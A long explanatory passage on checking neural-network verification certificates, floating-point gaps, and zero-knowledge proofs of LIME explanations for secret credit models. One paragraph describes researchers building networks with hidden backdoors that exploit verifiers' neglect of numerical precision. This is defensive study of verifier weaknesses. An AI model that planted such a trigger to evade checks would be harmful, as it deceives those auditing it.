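The 37% reduction came from a small wine classifier that also uses two other activation functions. LeakyReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0, and maxpool returns the largest of several values. Both are made of straight pieces, so the verifier can create one branch for each piece. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth curves and can't be split this way. In 2022, Isac and colleagues left them for future work.

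### Learning from contradictions

A certificate also shows which splits caused a contradiction. In the second leaf of the example, f2 = 0 conflicts with f2 ≥ 0.25, regardless of the first neuron's state. The verifier can therefore treat the second neuron as active in every branch and skip the inactive case from then on.

In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) build a verifier around this idea by combining Marabou with a SAT solver that treats "this neuron is active" as a true-or-false variable. When Marabou finds a contradiction, PICID uses the proof to identify the splits responsible and gives the SAT solver a clause that rules out that combination. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes another way to reuse results, by merging bounds from two branches. If an output is at most 3 in one branch and at most 5 in the other, it was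 at most 5 before the split, and a checker can confirm this from the two certificates.

PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so the existing checker Carcara can read them. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it uses exact arithmetic and has much less code than PICID. On UNSAT queries, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that wrote proofs in the same format.

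Isac and colleagues report that over 99% of PICID's proofs were valid, but that figure excludes answers that had no proof and checks that didn't finish. The parallel version of PICID gave 598 UNSAT answers, and Carcara fully confirmed 527 of them, or 88%. Of the other 71, 54 had no proof because preprocessing had settled the query, and 12 had checks that ran out of time or memory. Three had proofs with steps marked as unproven, and two had invalid proofs.

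PICID also gave one wrong answer, reporting UNSAT on a query for which Marabou found a counterexample. The proof had unproven steps in the branches where the error could have occurred, so a user who required a complete proof would have rejected the answer.

### Verifiers that propagate bounds

The fastest verifiers get much of their speed from computing bounds layer by layer through the network. In the two-neuron example, b1 is between 1 and 4, and so is f1. Then b2 is between −8 and −2, so f2 and y are both 0. This settles the query without a split. The certificate can be the list of ranges, and the checker can recompute each range from the previous one.

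Ranges ignore how neurons' values are related, though. Suppose two neurons both output the same input value, which is between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −1 to 1.

CROWN, a well-known method, loses less information because its bounds are linear expressions. For example, if a ReLU's input b is between −1 and 3, its output f is at most 0.75(b + 1). A checker confirms this by showing that the line never falls below the ReLU. Because the ReLU has only two straight pieces, it is enough to compare the line with the ReLU at b = −1, 0 and 3. A smooth activation function would need a more elaborate argument. Isac and colleagues would like to add bounds like CROWN's to Marabou's proofs but expect this to be inherently more complex.

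*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that checks CROWN-style certificates in Lean 4, a programming language and theorem prover. An outside verifier can produce the certificate, but Lean checks it before accepting the result. Engineers usually convert a network to another format before verifying it, and the conversion can change the network's behavior, for instance how it pads the edges of an image. A valid certificate may then describe a different network from the original. TorchLean avoids this kind of encoding error by using one definition of the network for both running and checking it.

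Few verifiers produce proofs. Isac and colleagues count only "a handful" and cite two, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Cordeiro and colleagues also list α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, NNV and ERAN as available verifiers, but the PICID paper doesn't cite any of these four as proof-producing tools.

A fast verifier can produce proofs that are hard to check. NeuralSAT solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries, 135 of them UNSAT, while the parallel version of PICID solved 155. But NeuralSAT's checker confirmed only 58 of its UNSAT answers, compared with 98 for PICID. NeuralSAT's proofs are compact and leave much of the work to the checker, which repeatedly calls an optimisation solver that rounds its numbers. PICID's developers ran this comparison, and for technical reasons they could obtain NeuralSAT's proofs on only one benchmark.

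The networks in all these experiments are far smaller than the image classifiers and language models in everyday use. PICID's networks had between 64 and 1,024 neurons. The largest network in the proof-shrinking tests had 1,750 neurons and classified handwritten digits. On that network, the most successful method proved 122 of 189 queries UNSAT, and the other 67 reached the five-hour limit.

### Explanations within a distance

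If a lender uses a neural network, testing whether a set of features is sufficient becomes a verification query. Over the whole feature space, many neurons can be either active or inactive, so the query may need a huge number of splits. A distance-restricted abductive explanation considers only inputs near the applicant v. It is a minimal set X of features such that

for every x within distance ε of v: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

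Suppose the lender's network uses monthly income x1 and savings x2, both in thousands of euros. It has one neuron and grants the loan if

2x1 − 2·ReLU(4 − x2) − 5 ≥ 0

An applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 3 scores 10 − 2 − 5 = 3 and gets the loan. If each number can change by at most 1 but her income stays at 5, her savings are between 2 and 4, so the ReLU returns at most 2 and the score is at least 10 − 4 − 5 = 1. Her income alone is therefore enough to guarantee the loan in this region. The proof needs no split because 4 − x2 is never negative here.

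Income can't be dropped from the explanation, because an applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 2 scores 8 − 4 − 5 = −1. The certificate therefore consists of one proof and one counterexample. It also has to state how far the inputs may change, because the explanation depends on that distance. Income is not enough in general, since an applicant with an income of 5 and no savings scores −3. If each number can change by only 0.5, the score is always at least 1 and the explanation is the empty set.

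A program can find an explanation by freeing one feature at a time, as the algorithm for monotonic classifiers does, but with a verifier query in place of the two runs of the model. The certificate needs only the UNSAT proof for the final set of fixed features and a counterexample for each feature in that set. The search has already produced these counterexamples. Each one matches the applicant on every other feature that was fixed at the time, which includes all the other features in the final explanation.

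A digit classifier has ten classes, so "a different decision" can mean any of the nine other digits. PICID can't yet handle these alternatives in a single query, so its developers split each query into nine. An explanation then needs nine proofs, plus one counterexample for every pixel it contains.

Finding the explanation takes far more work. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so the search could require 7,056 queries. On the UNSAT digit queries that every tested configuration solved, the parallel version of PICID averaged about 50 seconds per query on 16 processor cores. At that rate, the search would take about four days. Carcara took about 8 seconds per proof on the same queries, so it could check nine such proofs in just over a minute. Across all the digit queries that PICID proved UNSAT, including harder ones, solving a query took almost nine minutes on average and checking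 its proof took more than four.

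## What remains on trust after the check passes

Someone who has checked all nine proofs for a digit image knows that nine sets of constraints have no solution. To conclude anything about the classifier, she also has to assume that the checker works, that the constraints describe the classifier in use, and that the formal property is the one she cares about. These assumptions concern the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to justify the conclusion people draw from it. Researchers have made some parts of this base very small but have done little to reduce others.

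### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that rounds its numbers, and nobody has proved it correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues describe a replacement in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. They wrote it in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could prove the checker correct in the same language.

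Desmartin and colleagues proved that if the checker accepts a proof tree for a set of linear equations, a lower and an upper bound on every variable, and a list of ReLU rules, then no solution satisfies all of these constraints. Their argument follows the structure of the tree. At each leaf, Farkas' lemma shows that the constraints have no solution. At each split, any solution to the constraints above the split also satisfies the constraints of at least one branch, so the split misses no solution. The argument covers splits on a neuron and splits on a single variable, such as "x is at most 3" and "x is at least 3".

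The theorem covers acceptance only. A checker that rejected every certificate would satisfy it too, so only experiments can show that this one is useful. Desmartin and colleagues ran it on 456 proofs about two small networks. One has 137 ReLU neurons and predicts collisions between vehicles on curved paths, and the other has 32 and steers a robot. The checker accepted all 456 proofs. These are the average times in seconds:

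| | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou solves the query | 5.40 | 5.62 |
| C++ checker | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 | 26.72 |

The verified checker is therefore about 8,000 times slower than the C++ one on the first network and about 900 times slower on the second. It also takes more than four times as long as Marabou needed to find the answer, although checking is usually faster than solving. Exact arithmetic accounts for part of the slowdown. Another likely cause is that the program stores its numbers, most of which are zero, in plain lists. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), an earlier report on the project, the same researchers also tried a structure that skips the zeros. It ran faster, but they focused their proofs on lists, which they found easier to reason about.

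The researchers excluded proofs larger than 5 MB from the experiments and switched off the lemmas that rely on a ReLU rule, such as the one that removes the need for splits in the previous section's two-neuron example. Verifying larger networks depends heavily on such lemmas, so the verified checker is not yet ready to replace the C++ one.

The C++ checker accepted the same 456 proofs, so the comparison exposed no mistake in it. The theorem adds a guarantee about certificates that nobody has produced yet, including any designed to exploit a bug.

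### Exact proofs and rounded networks

Imandra's exact arithmetic removes rounding errors from the check, but the network still rounds when it runs. Computers usually store its numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and drops the rest. Marabou's constraints don't model this rounding.

A property proved for exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs on a machine that rounds. For example, suppose a network has one input x, one neuron f = ReLU(x + 1000) and the output y = f − 1000. Without rounding, y equals x for every positive x. If a lender grants a loan whenever y is at least 0.2, a verifier can prove that everyone with x between 0.3 and 0.5 gets one. But on a machine that keeps three significant digits, an applicant with x = 0.4 is refused, because the sum 1000.4 is rounded to 1000 and the output is 0. The proof is valid for exact arithmetic, but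 this applicant is a counterexample on that machine. Ordinary 32-bit floating point keeps about seven digits, and the same error occurs if the constant is 100 million instead of 1000.

Training is unlikely to produce constants like these, but in 2021 Jia and Rinard showed that the problem also occurs outside toy cases. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, their algorithm invalidates safety certificates from verifiers that assume exact arithmetic by finding floating-point counterexamples. The discrepancy remained when Cordeiro and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025. They list Marabou and α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that work with real numbers, and observe that most publications assume without saying so that the guarantee also holds for the running network.

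Verifying the rounded computation directly is difficult because its result depends on the order of the operations. On the three-digit machine, (0.4 + 1000) − 1000 is 0, while 0.4 + (1000 − 1000) is 0.4. ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, does not record this order. Parallel hardware can change the order from run to run, GPU software may choose among several methods for the same layer, and some systems merge layers to save time. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy between platforms for a complete image-recognition pipeline. That figure includes camera noise and doesn't measure how often a verified property fails, but it makes it risky to assume that a certificate for one machine holds on another.

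General-purpose software verifiers can analyse the code that performs the calculation, including its rounding, but they struggle with the size and complexity of neural network code. Another approach is to convert the network to whole numbers, usually of 8 bits, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order if the total fits in the available space. But the converted network is a different model and needs verifiers built for whole-number arithmetic.

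A safety margin can also help. In the earlier example with monthly income and savings, the proof showed that the applicant's score stayed at 1 or above, while the loan threshold was 0. Rounding can't change that decision unless the errors add up to more than 1. A certificate could include a proven limit on the total error, but whoever works out the limit has to know which operations the machine performs.

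### The record of the verifiers

Most verifiers don't produce certificates, so a user has to trust the whole program and can judge it only by its record. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, has compared such programs on shared benchmarks since 2020. If one verifier reports UNSAT and another finds a counterexample, as happened with PICID and Marabou, running the network on the counterexample shows which is right.

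Verifiers can also report false counterexamples. Cordeiro and colleagues report that on some VNN-COMP benchmarks, verifiers produced counterexamples that disappear when the network is run in floating point. Running the network once exposes these errors, but a wrong UNSAT result can go unnoticed. On the hardest queries, only one verifier may produce an answer, leaving nothing to compare it with. Even when several verifiers agree, they may all be wrong for the same reason, such as assuming exact arithmetic.

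A tougher test is to build a network with a known flaw and see whether verifiers miss it. Zombori and colleagues (whose work Cordeiro and colleagues also describe) built networks with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a network's behaviour. Verifiers that ignore numerical precision can't detect these backdoors. Such a test is weak evidence of how often verifiers give wrong answers about ordinary networks. It matters most to someone buying a network from a supplier she doesn't trust, because the supplier could choose weights that exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

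A proof certificate would not help with these backdoors. The checker would confirm, correctly, that the ideal network is safe.

### From the constraints back to the model

The Imandra theorem holds for whatever constraints the checker receives. These include bounds on the hidden neurons, which Marabou calculates before the search by passing the input ranges through the network. An error in these bounds can make the whole proof worthless. In the two-neuron example, b1 = x1 − x2 lies between 1 and 4. If a bug recorded its upper limit as 0.5, no input would satisfy the constraints. Multiplying the first equation by −1 gives −x1 + x2 + b1 = 0, but the left side would be at most −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The checker would accept this as a refutation, so the user could "prove" any property of the network. A recipient can guard against this by recalculating the bounds, which takes one pass through the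 layers.

Anyone relying on the check also needs the right weights and operations. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion of networks to ONNX, a file format for neural networks, as largely manual and unverified. ONNX also lacks a formal definition of its operations. Its documentation explained convolution, a standard operation in image classifiers, in a single sentence, and it refers readers to other software for details of some operations. Two engineers could follow the documentation and still build different networks from the same file. A working group is now developing a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems.

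Until such a definition exists, most of the evidence for an encoding comes from testing. The recipient can run the deployed model on many inputs and check that the constraints give the same outputs, up to rounding. Any larger difference shows that the encoding is wrong, but agreement on even a million inputs does not prove it right. Better still, she can generate the constraints from the model file with her own program instead of using the ones supplied. She still needs evidence, such as a cryptographic commitment to the model, that the file she read is the one the lender runs.

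### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Most verifiers accept properties written in VNN-LIB, a language in which users can only ask whether an input with certain features exists. A user who wants to prove that something always holds has to write down its opposite by hand, and this is easy to get wrong. Suppose she wants to prove that a digit classifier always recognises a certain image as a 7, even after small changes to the pixels. The opposite is that, for some changed image, at least one other digit scores as high as 7. If she writes "every other digit" instead of "at least one other digit", a result of UNSAT (no such image exists) means only that 7 never comes last. The proof will pass any checker, even though the classifier may still mistake a changed image for a 1.

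This mistake would also be hard to find by reading the file. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example of a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. VNN-LIB has no formal semantics, so users can't prove that a program reads or writes it correctly. Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let users write the property in a short, readable form and translate it automatically. A person can then review what she asked for, but she also has to trust the translator.

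Mistakes can also arise in translating between a network's numbers and the things they stand for. A network may receive "has a guarantor" as 1 and "has no guarantor" as 0. Because verification requires more computation with every either-or condition, engineers commonly allow all values from 0 to 1. A proof for the whole range still covers both possible answers, but a counterexample may describe an applicant with a value of 0.97, which no real applicant can have. Like the person with an impossible income in the dispute over PyXAI, such a counterexample provides no information about real customers.

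In physical systems, proving a property of the network may not be enough to show that the whole system is safe. Komendantskaya describes a car whose network controls the brakes as it approaches the car in front. A verifier could prove that the network brakes with at least a certain force whenever the gap exceeds the distance needed to slow down. To conclude that the cars won't collide, engineers need two further proofs. One relates the network's scaled inputs and outputs to real distances, speeds and braking forces, and the other applies the equations of motion. Here the equations assume that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so if it brakes, the cars may collide even though the network does everything the certificate guarantees.

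Mathematicians face the same difficulty with machine-written proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced by an unreleased model, with claimed results on 372 groups of problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean.

A Lean proof relieves the reader of checking the argument, but she still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and "a − b is never negative" is true for every pair of natural numbers. Someone who read it as ordinary subtraction would conclude that 5 isn't larger than 3. An extra condition in the statement can also mislead the reader. If a conjecture concerns all whole numbers and its formal version covers only those above 100, Lean will accept a correct proof of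 the weaker result.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the revisions dealt with problems in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean would reject a step that depended on a sign error, but a wrong hypothesis in a formal statement can go unnoticed.

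OpenAI says its own audit found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI released about half the results without full verification, according to a company representative.

Outsiders had confirmed little in the days after the release. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians had not confirmed the claims about famous problems, and that an advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that group had confirmed the breakthroughs. Engadget may have taken as confirmation the group's statement that the batch included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions. That statement is weaker evidence than a named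 mathematician vouching for a particular proof.

Some claims about a proof are not part of its formal statement. OpenAI said that a single agent, given a single prompt, had produced nearly every paper. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results. Lean can't check them, because a proof is equally valid whether a model found it on the first attempt or the thousandth.

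Lean also cannot establish that a result is new. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that the problems came from a website that marked them as open. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, so the announcement was wrong even if the mathematics was correct.

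### Who checks the checker?

A sceptic could object that checking only postpones the problem. Marabou needs a checker, the checker needs a proof, Imandra has to check that proof, and presumably somebody should check Imandra. If every program needs another to check it, the user always has to trust one that hasn't been checked.

After the check passes, she has much less to trust than at the beginning. Marabou is a large library that runs on several platforms, whereas the central function of the verified checker is 15 lines long and calls a few helpers, such as one that updates the bounds after a split. She doesn't have to take even those lines on trust, because the theorem covers them. She also doesn't have to read the theorem's proof, in which the part about Farkas' lemma alone takes nearly 200 lines. She does have to read the theorem's statement, including the definition of a solution as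 a list of numbers that satisfies the equations, the bounds and the ReLU rules.

Someone who relies on the check must still trust Imandra, a large industrial product with a lot of built-in automation, as well as the compiler, exact arithmetic library and processor needed to run the checker. The argument for trusting these is that many unrelated projects depend on them, so their users have many chances to notice a fault. Some other theorem provers, including Lean and Coq, further reduce how much must be trusted by passing each finished proof to a small core program whose check determines whether the proof is accepted.

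The effort of proving the theorem about the checker is also spread over many uses, because the theorem applies to every proof tree in the required format, whichever network it concerns and whichever version of Marabou produced it.

Some users may not need a verified checker. They could instead run two unverified checkers, written separately in different languages, so that each can catch programming mistakes in the other. The C++ checker takes at most a few hundredths of a second on the networks in the table, so a second one of similar speed would add almost no running time.

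The trusted base may grow again as verifiers handle harder questions. Komendantskaya expects a new generation of verifiers to give guarantees about probabilities, and certificates for these guarantees would depend on formal libraries of probability theory. Users would then have to understand more definitions to know what a theorem means.

The objection does hold for the parts of the trusted base that lie outside any proof. Another checker can't show that the lender's constraints came from the model the lender runs, or that "enough" in the customer's letter means what the formal definition says. People have to settle such questions by reading definitions and comparing files. In the Austrian case, the definition of an abductive explanation fits on one line, and an expert could explain it to the refused customer in a few minutes. Comparing the files is harder, because the credit agency may refuse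 to show its model to anyone she trusts.

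## Checking an explanation when the model is secret

A lender that keeps its model secret may have a reason to describe it misleadingly. If it refused a customer because of her postcode, an honest explanation could help her prove discrimination in court, while "your savings were too low" gives her little to contest. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts (2022)* argues that a model's decision has no single correct explanation, so such a lender can pick a harmless one from many defensible candidates without attacking the explanation method.

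Secrecy also makes cheating easier. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a lender can decide with one model and explain with another, use a special model for certain applicants, or change the model after an audit. The lender can also adjust the explanation program's settings until the result looks innocent. Comparing many customers' explanations might expose this, but each customer has only her own. ExpProof is designed to let her check that the lender ran an agreed explanation method on a fixed model, without seeing the model.

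### Fixing the model in advance

The lender commits to its model by publishing a short string calculated from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights (the commitment is "hiding"), and the lender can't later find different weights that match it (the commitment is "binding").

The lender can commit to its model using a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. Hashing alone wouldn't hide a small model, because there are only 256 possible yes-or-no rules about an applicant's income, guarantor and savings, and an outsider could hash them all to see which one matches. The lender therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it. To open the commitment, the lender gives an auditor the file and the number, and the auditor recalculates the string.

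The lender has to publish the string where everyone sees the same one. Otherwise it could give each customer a different string and use a different model for each.

### Proving a claim about hidden weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an example from *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs (2025)*, a citizen proves that she qualifies for a benefit without disclosing her income. These proofs have to meet three requirements:

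- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the rules, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, even a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting it accepted.
- Zero knowledge: even a cheating verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

A classic protocol for colouring graphs shows how this is possible. The five people from the earlier example, A to E, each refuse to work with two of the others, and the five refusals form a loop. They can split into three teams but not two. Suppose the prover knows a split into three and wants to keep it secret. He assigns the colours red, green and blue to the teams at random and makes a separate commitment to each person's colour. The verifier picks one of the five refusals, and the prover opens the commitments for the two people involved. She sees two different colours but learns nothing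 about the rest of the split, because he assigned the colours at random. They then repeat the procedure with a new random assignment.

A prover without a valid split has at least one line whose ends have the same colour, so each round has at least a one in five chance of exposing him. His chance of getting through 100 rounds undetected is at most about one in five billion.

Yadav and colleagues cite a theorem that zero-knowledge proofs exist for every claim in NP, meaning every claim with a short witness that a program can check quickly. One such claim is that some set of weights matches this commitment and produces a refusal for this applicant. The weights are the witness. Practical systems replace the verifier's random choices with the output of a hash function, so the prover can write the whole proof into one file.

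This soundness is weaker than that of the refutations in earlier sections. A valid refutation leaves no chance of error, while a practical zero-knowledge proof is sound only if the prover can't solve certain hard mathematical problems. ExpProof's commitments also depend on public parameters calculated from a secret number. Anyone who kept that number could forge proofs, so users must trust that whoever generated the parameters destroyed it.

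### How LIME explains a decision

ExpProof produces explanations with LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You? (2016)* introduced to explain any classifier by approximating it near one input. LIME creates artificial applicants by making small random changes to the customer's data, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the model's outputs and reports the features with the largest coefficients.

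Let z₁ to zₙ be the artificial applicants, f(zᵢ) the model's output for each and πᵢ a weight that is larger for those closer to the customer. LIME looks for the coefficients w that minimise

Σ πᵢ ( f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ )² + α Σ |wⱼ|

The first part measures how badly the formula fits. The second, weighted by a fixed number α, penalises large coefficients and pushes small ones to exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short. Statisticians call this kind of problem a LASSO.

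LIME can return an empty explanation. The neural network in an earlier example grants a loan to an applicant with a monthly income of €5,000 and savings of €3,000, and to everyone whose income and savings each differ from hers by at most €500. If LIME samples only these people, every output is the same, so a constant fits perfectly and both coefficients are zero.

Yadav and colleagues offer a variant, BorderLIME, for such cases. It takes small steps away from the applicant in several random directions until the decision changes, then runs LIME at the nearest point where that happened. For this applicant, the nearest refusals are at an income of about 4.25 and savings of about 2.25. Losing a euro of income there has the same effect as losing a euro of savings, so the two features get roughly equal coefficients.

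### ExpProof step by step

Before any customer applies, the lender publishes a commitment to its weights and another to a random number. The model's architecture is public, and the lender either publishes LIME's settings or commits to them too. For each customer, the protocol then works as follows:

1. The customer sends her data and a random number of her own.
2. The lender adds the two random numbers and uses a hash function to generate the artificial applicants from the sum. It fixed its own number before it saw hers, so it can't try one sample after another until a harmless explanation appears.
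3. It runs the model on the customer and on every artificial applicant, and proves that each output comes from the committed weights.
4. It calculates how much weight each artificial applicant gets. The formula contains an exponential, which the proof system can't calculate directly, so the lender proves that its values match a precomputed table.
5. It fits the linear formula and proves that the fit is close to the best possible.
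6. It sends the customer the decision, the largest coefficients and the proof.

Fitting the formula requires a search, which would take a lot of computation inside a zero-knowledge proof. The lender therefore runs the search outside the proof and uses a quantity called the duality gap to prove only that the result is good enough.

A problem with one coefficient shows how this works. Suppose the lender has to minimise

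p(w) = (w − 3)²/2 + |w|

and claims that w = 2 is best, which gives p(2) = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. As evidence, it supplies a number u between −1 and 1. For any such u, |w| is at least uw, so p(w) is at least (w − 3)²/2 + uw. That expression is smallest at w = 3 − u, where it equals

d(u) = 3u − u²/2

So p(w) is never lower than d(u), whatever w is. The lender chooses u = 1, and d(1) is 2.5, the same as p(2). No w can make p(w) lower than 2.5, so w = 2 is optimal.

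The duality gap, p(w) − d(u), is zero here. Like the multipliers from Farkas' lemma, u takes work to find but is easy to check.

Rounding usually prevents a gap of exactly zero, so ExpProof accepts any gap up to a public limit. With a limit of 0.01, the verifier would reject w = 1, because p(1) = 3, but would accept any w from about 1.86 to 2.14. A high limit would leave the lender some freedom to choose its coefficients.

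### Costs and fidelity

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three standard data sets about people's income or credit, with 14 to 23 features. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 neurons and fewer than a thousand weights, and their random forests had five or six trees. They rounded the networks' weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about 1%. The guarantee covers the rounded model, so the lender should use that model for its decisions.

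Each explanation used 300 artificial applicants and listed five features. For neural networks with standard LIME, the lender needed at most 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer needed at most 0.12 seconds to check it. The proof took up at most 13 KB. Yadav and colleagues recommend a version that draws the artificial applicants from a normal distribution and gives them all equal weight. Its average costs were:

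| Model | Method | Proving (minutes) | Checking (seconds) | Proof size (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 | 0.11 | 10.4 |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 | 0.30 | 18.3 |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 | 0.14 | 16.2 |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 | 0.44 | 17.3 |

Fidelity was measured as the share of 1,000 points drawn around each customer for which the linear formula and the model agreed on the class. The versions of standard LIME differed little. BorderLIME did at least as well, and using 5,000 artificial applicants instead of 300 improved the results. But an explanation can score high without being informative. If the model gives all 1,000 points the same decision, a constant formula can agree with it every time.

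Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) produced similar proofs for image explanations in *Cognitive oracles*. Their networks, with 463 and 23,365 parameters, compare satellite photos to decide whether a landowner has kept enough vegetation to earn carbon credits. If the landowner disputes the result, a jury can ask which parts of the photo mattered. The explanation method masks the photo in different ways and measures how the network's score changes, so it also needs many runs of the network. Combining the proofs for these runs into one took more than two hours, and checking the combined proof took less than half a second.

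### When the procedure is correct and the explanation is wrong

An accepted ExpProof proof means that LIME, with the stated settings, produced this explanation from the committed model. LIME itself can give a false impression of a model, so Yadav and colleagues go too far when they say, in a summary for lay readers, that the system ensures explanations are "truthful".

The medical model from an earlier section, which flags patients with very low or very high blood pressure, is an example. Suppose it flags readings below 90 or above 140, and LIME explains the result for a patient at 115 using artificial patients at 75, 95, 115, 135 and 155. The model flags only the first and last, so the best straight line through its outputs is flat. LIME therefore gives blood pressure a coefficient of zero, although the model uses nothing else. A lender or hospital could prove that it carried out every step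 of this calculation correctly.

Because LIME samples at random, its explanations can also vary between runs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation? (2019)* identifies several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness (2026)* found LIME less stable than SHAP. If a customer applied to ExpProof twice with different random numbers, she could get two different explanations, each with a valid proof.

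A dishonest lender can also design its model to exploit LIME. Suppose the model receives every answer as 0 or 1, including whether the applicant lives in a certain district. ExpProof's artificial applicants have values such as 0.97. The lender could build a model that decides by district if all the answers are exactly 0 or 1, and by income otherwise. The model would then use district for every real applicant and income for every artificial one, so LIME would report income. The proof would still be valid because the trick is part of the committed model. *SHLIME (2025)* reports that purpose-built models can manipulate the explanations of both LIME and SHAP.

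Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't prevent this kind of attack. They suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof of how the lender trained the model, but somebody would still have to judge whether the training method and data were acceptable. A regulator or another outsider should choose LIME's settings, because a lender could otherwise test many combinations on past customers before committing to the one whose results look most harmless.

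The proof shows that the committed model gives the same result, but it can't show that this model made the decision. A lender could refuse a customer with one model and then prove an explanation for another that would also have refused her. This substitution fails whenever the two models disagree about a customer who asks for a proof.

### Proving a property of the model itself

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover claims about the model's behaviour. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which proves that a secret network's prediction stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given input. ExpProof's proofs, by contrast, concern only the inputs that LIME sampled.

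PANDA builds on CROWN, which bounds each layer of a network with linear expressions. The model's owner runs CROWN as usual, commits to the weights and every bound, and proves that the bounds are correct. For smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, this means proving that a straight line stays above or below a curve over an interval. The distance between the line and the curve can reach its minimum only at the ends of the interval or where the two have the same slope. These curves have any given slope at no more than two points, so four comparisons are enough. Stating whether those two points lie inside the interval would reveal something about the weights, so PANDA uses a stricter test that doesn't need this information.

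On a network with 2.9 million parameters that classifies handwritten digits, producing a proof took just under four minutes and checking it took about 10 seconds. CROWN alone takes less than half a second. The tested code used simpler cryptographic protocols that don't provide zero knowledge, and Zhong and colleagues estimate that the full versions would slow the prover only by a small constant factor. The proof covers a rounded version of the calculation, and they have only experimental evidence that rounding does no harm. CROWN also fails to prove some true claims.

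PANDA doesn't produce explanations, but similar proofs could certify one. For the applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 3, the certificate described earlier consists of a proof that her income alone is enough for approval and a counterexample, which is a particular applicant the model refuses. A lender could keep its weights secret by using CROWN's bounds for the proof about income and a zero-knowledge proof of the refusal for the counterexample. PANDA would need a small modification to hold income fixed, because it currently allows the same amount of change in every feature.

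*FairZK (2025)* describes zero-knowledge proofs about the fairness of neural networks. According to Zhong and colleagues, FairZK relies on aggregated statistics and gives weaker bounds than their approach. Like a certificate for an explanation, a fairness proof has to state the definition it uses.

### Larger models

Researchers have proved single outputs of much larger models. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning (2025)* gives the typical claim as "this prediction equals the output of the committed model on the declared input". *Toward Web 4.0 (2026)* reports that the zkLLM system can prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference (2026)* gives a proving time of 388 seconds and a checking time of 2.4 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model.

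An explanation takes more computation to prove than a single output because it depends on many outputs. *DiFR (2025)* reports that proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model takes 803 seconds. If LIME needed 300 separate runs, the proofs would take almost three days. *Beyond Training (2026)* reports that proving even a single output is too expensive for commercial use at the scale of today's leading models, and that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs.

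### An auditor who may see the model

The lender could instead show its model to an auditor who promises to keep it secret. Zhong and colleagues write that owners refuse to disclose their models' weights because the weights are valuable, help attackers, and can leak training data, which for a hospital may include patients' records. A confidentiality agreement reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. Under the CJEU's similar arrangement, an authority or a court sees the protected information.

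A zero-knowledge proof proves only a claim that somebody wrote down beforehand, whereas an auditor can also find problems that nobody thought to describe. If she read the lender's code, she might notice that it treats whole numbers differently from 0.97 and ask why. She could also examine the training data, try other explanation methods and check which model the lender's live system uses.

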